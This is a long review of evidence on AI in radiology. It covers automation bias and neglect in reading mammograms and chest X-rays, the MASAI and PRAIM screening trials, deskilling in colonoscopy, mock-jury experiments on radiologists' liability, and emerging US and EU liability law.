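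On the 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The software scores each mark from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured readers who were already worried. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks that scored between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers would have recalled her without AI, but only two with it. Readers may instead have recalled fewer women in general in the second round, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. All ten read without AI first, so the experiment cannot fully rule this out.

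The readers also had little experience with AI, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. After seeing the software miss a few cancers, they might learn to distrust it when it flags nothing. But in ordinary screening they would rarely find out about a missed cancer, and months of correct results could make them trust the software more.

One proposed remedy is for radiologists to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested both orders with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, secretly shifting 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the AI in 36% of the altered cases when they saw its advice first, and changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 34% when they saw it after their own reading.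 Reading first gave little protection in this experiment, although six readers are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

Radiologists made about half as many of these errors when the AI's advice came with heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the rate of following wrong advice fell from 42% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists. However, the readings with heatmaps came last, at least a month after the readings with AI alone, so the radiologists may have become more sceptical by then. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised experiment in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. Because it was randomised, this experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of successive readings, and it suggests that hospitals should not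 count on heatmaps to prevent errors.

In the mixed test sets of these three experiments, between 30% and 47% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The experiments are good evidence that automation bias exists, even among experienced radiologists, but the high error rates make them a poor basis for estimating how many patients it harms.

### Giving good advice too little weight

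Radiologists can also underuse AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The researchers judged each answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not improve the participants' average accuracy.

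When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their probability estimates were about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when they showed with high confidence that a finding was absent and did harm when they were uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. By contrast, access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

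Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by comparing the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. In a simplified form, their model is

log(new odds) = log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The odds here are the odds that a finding is present. The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the finding than among those without it. An ideal reasoner would have a b of 1. The radiologists' estimated b was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. This error alone would make AI less helpful than it could be, but not harmful.

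The harm comes from a second error, treating the AI's report as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI also reports possible pneumonia, which it does three times as often for patients with pneumonia as for others. If its report were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. But the report is probably based on the same shadow, so it adds little. If it should really multiply the odds by only 1.2, the correct probability is 23%. A radiologist who treats the report as independent but gives it half weight (b = 0.5) arrives at 30%, which is still too high.

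Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists keep making these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. Their experiment is limited support for such a broad conclusion, because it used an algorithm from 2019 and its main analysis covered two broad types of finding. It also measured accuracy against expert opinion, and the experts may have shared some of the participants' mistakes. Training might correct the errors, and under the same model, many more patients would then benefit from a radiologist who uses AI.

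Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) had earlier analysed 140 of these radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict how much the radiologists benefited from AI assistance. This does not contradict the mammography experiments, because inexperienced radiologists may gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice, leaving their net benefit about average.

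Yu and colleagues also show that researchers can overstate how much AI helps weaker radiologists if they measure unaided skill and improvement on the same cases. When Yu and colleagues did this, the weakest radiologists seemed to benefit most, but some had just been unlucky in the unaided readings and would have done better the next time anyway. When they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the link between the two was no longer statistically significant.

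Overruling good AI advice may also limit the benefit of drafted reports. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), six residents and two medical students reported on 35 chest X-rays, once in free text, once with an empty template and once with a template that AI had already filled in. Agreement with six experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 with free text and 0.71 with the filled template. The AI's own answers scored 0.81, so the readers' changes made the template worse on average. The average time per X-ray fell from 88 seconds with free text to 25 with the filled template, though most of the saving came from the template rather than the AI.

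The AI in this experiment was trained on X-rays from the same hospital. At another hospital, it might make more mistakes, and the readers' changes to its answers might be more useful. None of the readers was a fully trained radiologist. Khoobi and colleagues had also told them that the AI was still in development and could make mistakes, which probably made them more willing to change its answers.

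### The MASAI trial

Experiments with test sets cannot show whether AI leaves patients better or worse off. The best evidence on that comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

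The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. This rate should rise if radiologists often trusted AI that had overlooked a tumour. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

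The difference could be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with 35% fewer interval cancers or 18% more. The trial's protocol required evidence that AI does not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and the result narrowly met this requirement. It is still impressive given the reduction in radiologists' work. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses of MASAI found a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected at screening.

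Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. Suppose that, without AI, screening finds 74 cancers and another 26 appear later, so sensitivity is 74%. If AI increases the cancers found at screening by 29% and reduces those appearing later by 12%, the counts become 95 and 23, and sensitivity rises to 81%. If screening found 95 cancers but 26 still appeared later, sensitivity would be 79%.

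Finding the extra cancers at screening helps patients only if those cancers would otherwise have done harm. Some grow so slowly that a woman would never have noticed them, and finding these is called overdiagnosis. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), although this difference, too, may be due to chance.

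### The PRAIM study

The German PRAIM study covered more women than MASAI, but its radiologists chose when to use AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Some authors worked for Vara, which makes the software.

The software tagged about 57% of the examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag from the start. It also had a "safety net", which raised an alert after a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious if the software had classified it as highly suspicious. A wrong alert could therefore cause an unnecessary recall but, unlike the "normal" tag, could not lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer.

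After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The positive predictive value of a recall, the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 17.9% with AI and 14.9% without.

The results depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4), and the cancer detection rates were closer together (6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without). Eisemann and colleagues checked their method with a placebo comparison, in which AI should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the margin of error was about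 11 percentage points in either direction, so the check does not rule out a fairly large bias.

Overdiagnosis is also a bigger concern than in MASAI. About 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The 2025 paper has no data on interval cancers, so it does not show whether the extra detections prevented later disease.

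In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts from the AI during their daily work and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

The data also contain a hint of automation bias. Radiologists who used AI found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, while the control group found 25 in 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so the tag may have led radiologists to overlook about 16 cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds reading these examinations, compared with 30 seconds for examinations without a tag or an alert. This calculation uses unadjusted numbers and very few cancers, so the gap could also be due to chance or to who chose to use AI. Even if the gap is real, 16 missed cancers are far fewer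 than the 204 found after safety-net alerts.

### Why harm in experiments can go with benefit in screening

The experiment by Taib and colleagues and the MASAI trial can both be right, because the software catches most cancers. For example, it might flag 800 of 1,000 breast cancers and miss 200. If readers find 32 percentage points fewer of the missed cancers, as in the experiment, they overlook 64 more. Finding 8 percentage points more of the flagged cancers would make up for this.

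The fear of misdiagnosis is justified for a patient whose cancer the software has missed, since her radiologist may be less likely to find it than without AI. For women in breast screening as a whole, the evidence suggests that the fear is not justified. Radiologists' worry about being misled is reasonable in both cases. It is a reason to train readers and choose products that miss few cancers, but on this evidence it is not a reason to keep AI out of breast screening.

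Whether the software reduces missed cancers overall depends on its sensitivity. If it missed 500 of the 1,000 cancers instead of 200, readers would overlook 160 more of those 500 than they would without it. To offset this, their detection rate for the flagged cancers would have to rise by 32 percentage points, which may be impossible if they already find most of them.

MASAI and PRAIM tested AI in breast screening programmes, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and nearly all the women are healthy. They did not test software that looks for clots on emergency CT scans, measures tumours during treatment or drafts reports. A chest CT can show dozens of different problems, so a program that looks for one of them could distract the radiologist from another. The fear of misdiagnosis in these tasks is much harder to dismiss.

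In both studies, a radiologist also took part in every reading. Eisemann and colleagues simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This supports the recent European decision to let Vara's software report normal screening examinations without direct review by a radiologist, but the result comes from a simulation by a team that included Vara staff.

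### Other settings and newer software

In the United States, a single radiologist, often a generalist, usually reads each mammogram. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of an AI-supported workflow from DeepHealth. General radiologists detected 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the workflow and 4.99 with it, about the same as specialists with AI. The recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, or about 11 additional recalls for every additional cancer detected.

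The improvement may not be due to AI alone, because some mammograms also got a second radiologist's review. A breast specialist reviewed a mammogram if the AI flagged it as suspicious but the general radiologist had not recalled the woman. DeepHealth's own staff led the study, which had no data on interval cancers.

Outside breast imaging, much of the evidence still comes from test sets. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes an experiment in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate MRI scans. AI modestly improved their sensitivity for significant cancers, from 94.3% to 96.8%, and their specificity, from 46.7% to 50.1%. Half of the patients without significant cancer would still have received a false positive result.

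Some of the surveyed clinicians formed their opinions on much older software. US hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of detection software for mammograms, and insurers paid for it. Pesapane attributes its disappointing results partly to how radiologists used it when reading mammograms. If he is right, more accurate software alone will not be enough to improve results.

Newer software is more accurate, at least for mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares Google's mammography AI with the first of the two radiologists who read each of 115,973 British mammograms. The AI had higher sensitivity than the first reader (54.1% versus 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% versus 95.2%). Both sensitivities are low because the study counted cancers found up to 39 months after the mammogram, some of which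 nobody could have seen on it. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings.

When the researchers then ran the AI at 12 screening sites, without letting it influence patients' care, its scores differed from those in the earlier data, so they had to reset the threshold above which it flags a mammogram. Without this step, a hospital could have had many more false alarms or missed cancers than the published figures suggest. Clinicians therefore have reason to doubt that a product will perform as advertised in their own hospital, even when it is better than the average reader.

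These results come from programs built for one type of image, so they don't show how well a general chatbot reads scans. This matters because many of the AI users in the Indian dermatology survey relied on chatbots. Programs that combine images and text can draft chest X-ray reports that experts find acceptable under controlled conditions, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, but expert approval is a lower standard of evidence than a trial with patients.

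### Loss of skill

The most direct evidence that AI can weaken doctors' own performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

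According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study compared 795 colonoscopies done before four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 with 648 done afterwards. Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed all the procedures without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points means that about one patient in 17 may have left with an undetected adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

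The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Differences in the patients' age and sex do not explain it either. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27% lower after AI was introduced, and HMP Global Learning Network reports that they were 31% lower in an analysis that also accounted for age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the decline occurred in several centres and among most of the doctors.

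But the study compared two periods, and other things besides AI may have changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the detection rate. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI would have helped separate these explanations.

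Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have become used to the software's marks and searched less carefully without them, rather than lost any skill. The study ended in March 2022, only a few months after the centres introduced the software, and someone with thousands of colonoscopies behind them seems unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma so quickly. Less careful searching might improve soon after the doctors stopped using AI, whereas a lost skill would take longer to relearn, although the immediate effect on patients examined without AI is the same in both cases.

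The result also applies only to colonoscopies without AI. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in Britain said that AI still appears to increase detection overall. A doctor's weaker performance without the software may matter little if it is always available, but matters more if it breaks down or if doctors who search less carefully also become worse at noticing what the software misses.

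It is uncertain whether radiologists would show a similar decline. A doctor performing a colonoscopy has to move the camera and search at the same time, while a radiologist can return to a still image repeatedly. The Polish study also included no trainees, the group US physicians worry about most. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes how triage software could affect them: a resident who has been alerted to a haemorrhage on a scan never gets to look for it unprompted.

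## Mock-jury experiments on radiologists' liability

Radiologists who wrongly overrule AI may have to defend that decision in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that few legal precedents exist for such cases. Researchers have therefore turned to mock juries, in which they describe a lawsuit to members of the public and ask whether the doctor is to blame. In two such experiments on radiology, participants judged a radiologist more harshly for missing something that AI had flagged. The effect was smaller when participants learned how often the AI is wrong, or that the radiologist had first read the scan without it.

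### What the jury has to decide

A patient who sues a radiologist in the United States must show that the radiologist breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the injury. Radiologists breach this duty if they fall below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects of a competent clinician. Missing a finding is not automatically a breach. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) quotes a Wisconsin appeals court's ruling that a radiologist can read an X-ray with reasonable care and still miss an abnormality that the average radiologist would have found. Brady attributes 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors to perception, meaning that the radiologist did not notice something visible in retrospect.

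Jurors may find this distinction hard to accept, because a tumour looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. People who know how a case ended also tend to believe they would have predicted the outcome, a tendency called hindsight bias. Diagnostic errors account for 71% of malpractice cases in radiology, compared with 28% in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. The researchers suggest that payments are high partly because images are a lasting record that experts can criticise years later.

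An AI flag adds to this record. Unlike an expert witness, the software flagged the scan before the outcome was known, so the flag is evidence that the finding was detectable at the time. It also makes it harder for radiologists to argue that they did not notice anything, because dismissing a warning looks more like a mistake of judgement than one of perception.

### One mistake, five conditions

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the first of the two experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Xi and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants were 1,334 English-speaking adults living in the United States. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed lung cancer. Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five versions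 of the case and asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, yes or no. Answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

The table gives the share who did so, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
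| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged the finding the radiologist had missed, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient rose by 17 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. When the AI also missed the finding, the share did not differ significantly from the share without AI. So when jurors had no information about error rates, AI could damage the radiologist's defence but did little to help it. Bernstein calls this damage an "AI penalty".

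Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms are false removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case it lowered the share by only 6 points, and the 1% figure lowered it by 7. With about 136 people in each group, either difference could easily be due to chance, so a radiologist who has missed a cancer can't rely on error rates to persuade a jury. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that participants may have viewed the two diseases and their outcomes differently.

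In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains the effect of error rates by saying that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the result for false alarms, but the 1% figure may have worked differently. If software that is so rarely wrong missed the bleed, participants may have concluded that almost anyone would have. A higher error rate could test the two explanations against each other. If 20% of the AI's negative results were wrong, participants would have more reason to doubt the AI but less reason to think the bleed was hard to see.

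The 1% is also less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all negative results are correct when a disease is rare. The experiment's other figure, 50% of alarms being false, is low for a rare disease. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, 92% of the alarms were false, so a real defence lawyer might have a more persuasive figure than 50%.

### Reading the scan once or twice

For a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team recruited 282 adults online and reused the brain-bleed case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctors want a CT scan before they give t-PA, a drug that can make a brain bleed worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible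 brain damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's flag and reached the same conclusion both times, and 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient. The difference is 22 points with a margin of error of about 11, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes mock jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the counts work out to 41%.

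The 75% is close to the 72.9% in the first experiment, which makes the penalty more credible. The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist working without AI, so a second reading may remove the penalty altogether, although this comparison is between separate groups of participants. It is also unclear whether participants were rewarding the radiologist in the second version for forming an independent opinion or for making more effort. A third version, with both readings done after the flag, would show which matters.

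Some hospitals could not easily adopt the safer two-reading procedure. Triage software alerts the radiologist before anyone has opened the scan, as in the single-reading version, and withholding the alert until after a first reading would defeat its purpose. With software that marks suspicious areas, two readings are feasible but slower, and Bernstein describes this in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) as a trade-off that each practice has to settle for itself. The legal benefit may also be larger than the medical one, since Pesapane and colleagues found that reading first gave radiologists little protection against wrong AI advice. Nobody has tested whether a second reading helps the defence when the AI has also missed the finding.

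### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an older experiment that is often read as good news for doctors who use AI. About 2,000 US adults, recruited in March 2020, each read about an ovarian cancer patient whose doctor received advice from an approved AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

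Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
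| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |

Doctors who rejected standard advice got the lowest ratings in both years. They had departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice, and Tobia and colleagues conclude that people give weight to each. The researchers excluded 693 participants who failed comprehension checks, which left 401 people in one group and 284 in another, but the results were similar with everyone included.

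Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, and the gap for nonstandard advice was no longer significant. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the wording of the question also differed somewhat, so the two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable.

These results apply only partly to missed findings. Doctors choose a dose deliberately and can defend the choice by showing that competent colleagues would have made it too. If nobody disputes that they followed standard care, a judge may end the case before it reaches a jury. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed cannot defend the miss as an accepted option, and has to argue that they looked carefully and still missed it. An AI flag also differs from AI treatment advice, which works like a second opinion about what to do, because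 the flag is evidence of what was visible on the scan.

The experiments also differ in whether they included a group without AI. Tobia and colleagues had no such group, so their results cannot show whether accepting AI advice protects doctors or rejecting it hurts them. Bernstein and colleagues did include one, and when participants knew nothing about the AI's error rate, its clearest effect in their cases was to hurt radiologists who disagreed with it.

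### The incentive to order more tests

Baird argues in Penn State's statement that the legal risk of disagreeing with AI has become too high. A radiologist who is fairly sure that an alarm is false may still recommend another scan, because a lawyer could later use the dismissed alarm as evidence. The patient then has the worry and discomfort of further tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare. Doctors use the term "defensive medicine" for tests that serve mainly to prevent lawsuits.

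The argument is plausible, but the penalty alone would change decisions only in borderline cases. Suppose a radiologist considers only the risk of being sued and recommends a follow-up scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1.3%. In the brain-bleed experiment, the AI's flag made participants about 1.3 times as likely to side with the patient, which would lower the radiologist's threshold to about 1%. The number of extra scans would depend on how many flagged cases have a 1% to 1.3% chance of a bleed, which nobody seems to have measured. The radiologist might order extra scans even without the penalty, since someone else pays for them.

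*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, classifies the claim that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis. The mock-jury experiments measured the public's opinions, not radiologists' behaviour, and covered only missed findings. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm could also be sued, for instance if an unnecessary biopsy injures the patient, and a strong penalty for that mistake would discourage extra testing.

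One experiment gives little support to the argument that doctors defer to AI because they fear being sued. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Physicians who were told that they bore full responsibility were no more accurate than a control group. They also agreed with the AI less often than those who were told that they shared responsibility equally with it, although the argument predicts that they would agree more. But each group had only 24 physicians, they could not order tests, and reading on a screen that they were responsible is much less frightening than facing a lawsuit.

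### From mock jurors to real verdicts

Real juries side with patients far less often than the mock jurors did. In a review of 1,165 US lawsuits against radiologists from 2008 to 2018, described in Radiology Business' *Radiologists often favored in medical malpractice cases, but losses can cost millions*, patients won 23.4% of the cases that juries decided, and 44.5% of all the lawsuits were settled out of court. At TMLT, a Texas liability insurer, only 4% of radiology claims ended in a trial, and the radiologist won 87% of those. Part of the gap exists because insurers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose. The experiments' rates of 34% to 79% are still poor estimates of a radiologist's chance of losing, and the differences between conditions are more informative. Those differences also matter for settlements because both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind.

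Participants read a short text alone, while real jurors deliberate, and deliberation could make the penalty larger. If 56.3% of the public sides with the patient, at least seven of 12 randomly chosen jurors will do so 56% of the time. If 72.9% does, the figure rises to 92%. The gap would therefore grow from 17 points to 36 if juries simply adopted the view of their initial majority. Discussion might also reduce the gap, for example if one juror knows how often such software raises false alarms.

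Expert witnesses would probably help the radiologist on this point. Any competent defence would bring up the AI's false alarms, so the versions of the case that disclose them are more realistic. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of both radiology experiments, expects such figures to be relevant in court, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). The patient's expert would show the jury the bleed on the scan. That might make the radiologist look careless with or without AI, which would leave less room for a penalty.

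Participants also could not blame the hospital or the software company, and they applied US law. In Germany, judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore gave the chemotherapy case to 248 German physicians, who rated the doctor's decisions about 0.7 points more reasonable than US adults did. They too were harsher on a doctor who rejected standard advice than on one who accepted it (5.31 versus 6.03). It is unknown whether they would judge a missed bleed the same way.

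Even if the penalty is real, AI could lower radiologists' overall risk, because liability also depends on how often patients come to harm. Suppose radiologists without AI miss 100 bleeds and every patient sues. At the mock jurors' rates, 56 patients would win. If AI flags 80 of those bleeds and the radiologists heed 60 of the flags, they miss 40 bleeds, of which 20 were flagged, and about 25 patients win. The radiologists would be worse off only if they dismissed at least 64 of the 80 correct flags. This calculation leaves out any bleeds that radiologists overlook because the AI did not flag them, but there would have to be many of those to reverse the result. A department that usually heeds correct flags may well face fewer successful lawsuits than before, even though a radiologist who dismisses one has good reason to fear a jury.

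## Laws, professional standards and product evidence now in place

Mock jurors judge only whether a radiologist was careful enough, not whom the law allows an injured patient to sue. Clinicians who complain about missing law may mean this second question, the rules on which software a company may sell, or the rules on how a hospital should choose a product and keep checking it. Progress has been uneven. As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all have detailed rules for putting imaging AI on the market. Hospitals have plenty of advice, most of it voluntary, but courts have hardly begun to decide who pays when the software contributes to harm.

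### Malpractice and product liability

If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, as in the earlier example, a patient in the United States can sue the radiologist or the hospital for malpractice, but has to show that the reading fell below the standard of care. The patient can also sue the software company under product liability law, but has to show that the product had a defect, such as a flawed design or a missing warning.

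Both claims can fail. If the program finds 90% of such tumours, as its instructions state, the company can argue that it had disclosed that the program would miss some, including this one. The radiologist may also have looked carefully and still not seen the tumour. Patients could go uncompensated before AI too, because careful radiologists have always missed some tumours. But now the radiologist can argue that the software marked nothing, and the company can argue that the radiologist had the final say.

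According to AJMC, US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute divides responsibility between a doctor and an AI system. Sheppard, the law professor who worked on the mock-jury experiments, told AJMC that software companies typically face little risk of liability in these cases and will probably get better at protecting themselves.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death lawsuit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Makers of imaging AI could try the same argument, since the US definitions of their products also leave the diagnosis to the clinician. But an Alabama ruling does not bind courts in other states, and a heart-screening tool differs from software that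 marks a bleed on a scan.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was speaking about AI in general, and there are still too few precedents in radiology to tell whether judges will follow this trend or the Alabama ruling.

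Imaging AI usually reaches the US market through FDA clearance, which gives companies only limited protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims against makers of cleared devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most such claims, but only for devices that had gone through the FDA's strictest form of approval. A patient can therefore sue the maker of a cleared nodule detector, but may find it hard to prove a defect.

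### Proposals to protect US physicians

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the association wants those who required or sold it to be responsible for harmful errors.

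*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes an American Medical Association framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses. Under such a clause, a hospital might have to pay for a lawsuit against the company that sold it the software.

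The proposed protection would work best where the physician had no chance to catch the error. Suppose a triage program fails to flag a brain bleed and the scan stays at the bottom of the queue for three hours. The radiologist used the program as intended and could not have known the scan was urgent. It seems reasonable not to hold the radiologist liable for the delay.

The association's proposal would probably do less for a radiologist who dismisses a correct alert, the situation in which mock jurors were harshest. The product worked in that case, and the radiologist made the mistake. A law that also covered such mistakes would remove one reason to take alerts seriously. Radiologists who fear being sued over a dismissed alert may therefore get little relief from the proposal, depending on how lawmakers define "used as intended".

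Protecting physicians from liability could also leave patients with nobody to sue, if companies can still use their licence agreements to avoid liability. Compulsory insurance does not solve this, because an insurer pays only when the company is liable. Lawmakers would also have to make it easier to hold companies liable.

### New rules in Europe, older ones in China

The EU has taken roughly this approach in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

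The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date. Many programs now used in European hospitals will therefore remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

Under the new directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. The court will presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so a licence like the one in Alabama would not be enough to protect it. But the company could still argue that a program has no defect if it finds 90% of tumours, as its instructions state.

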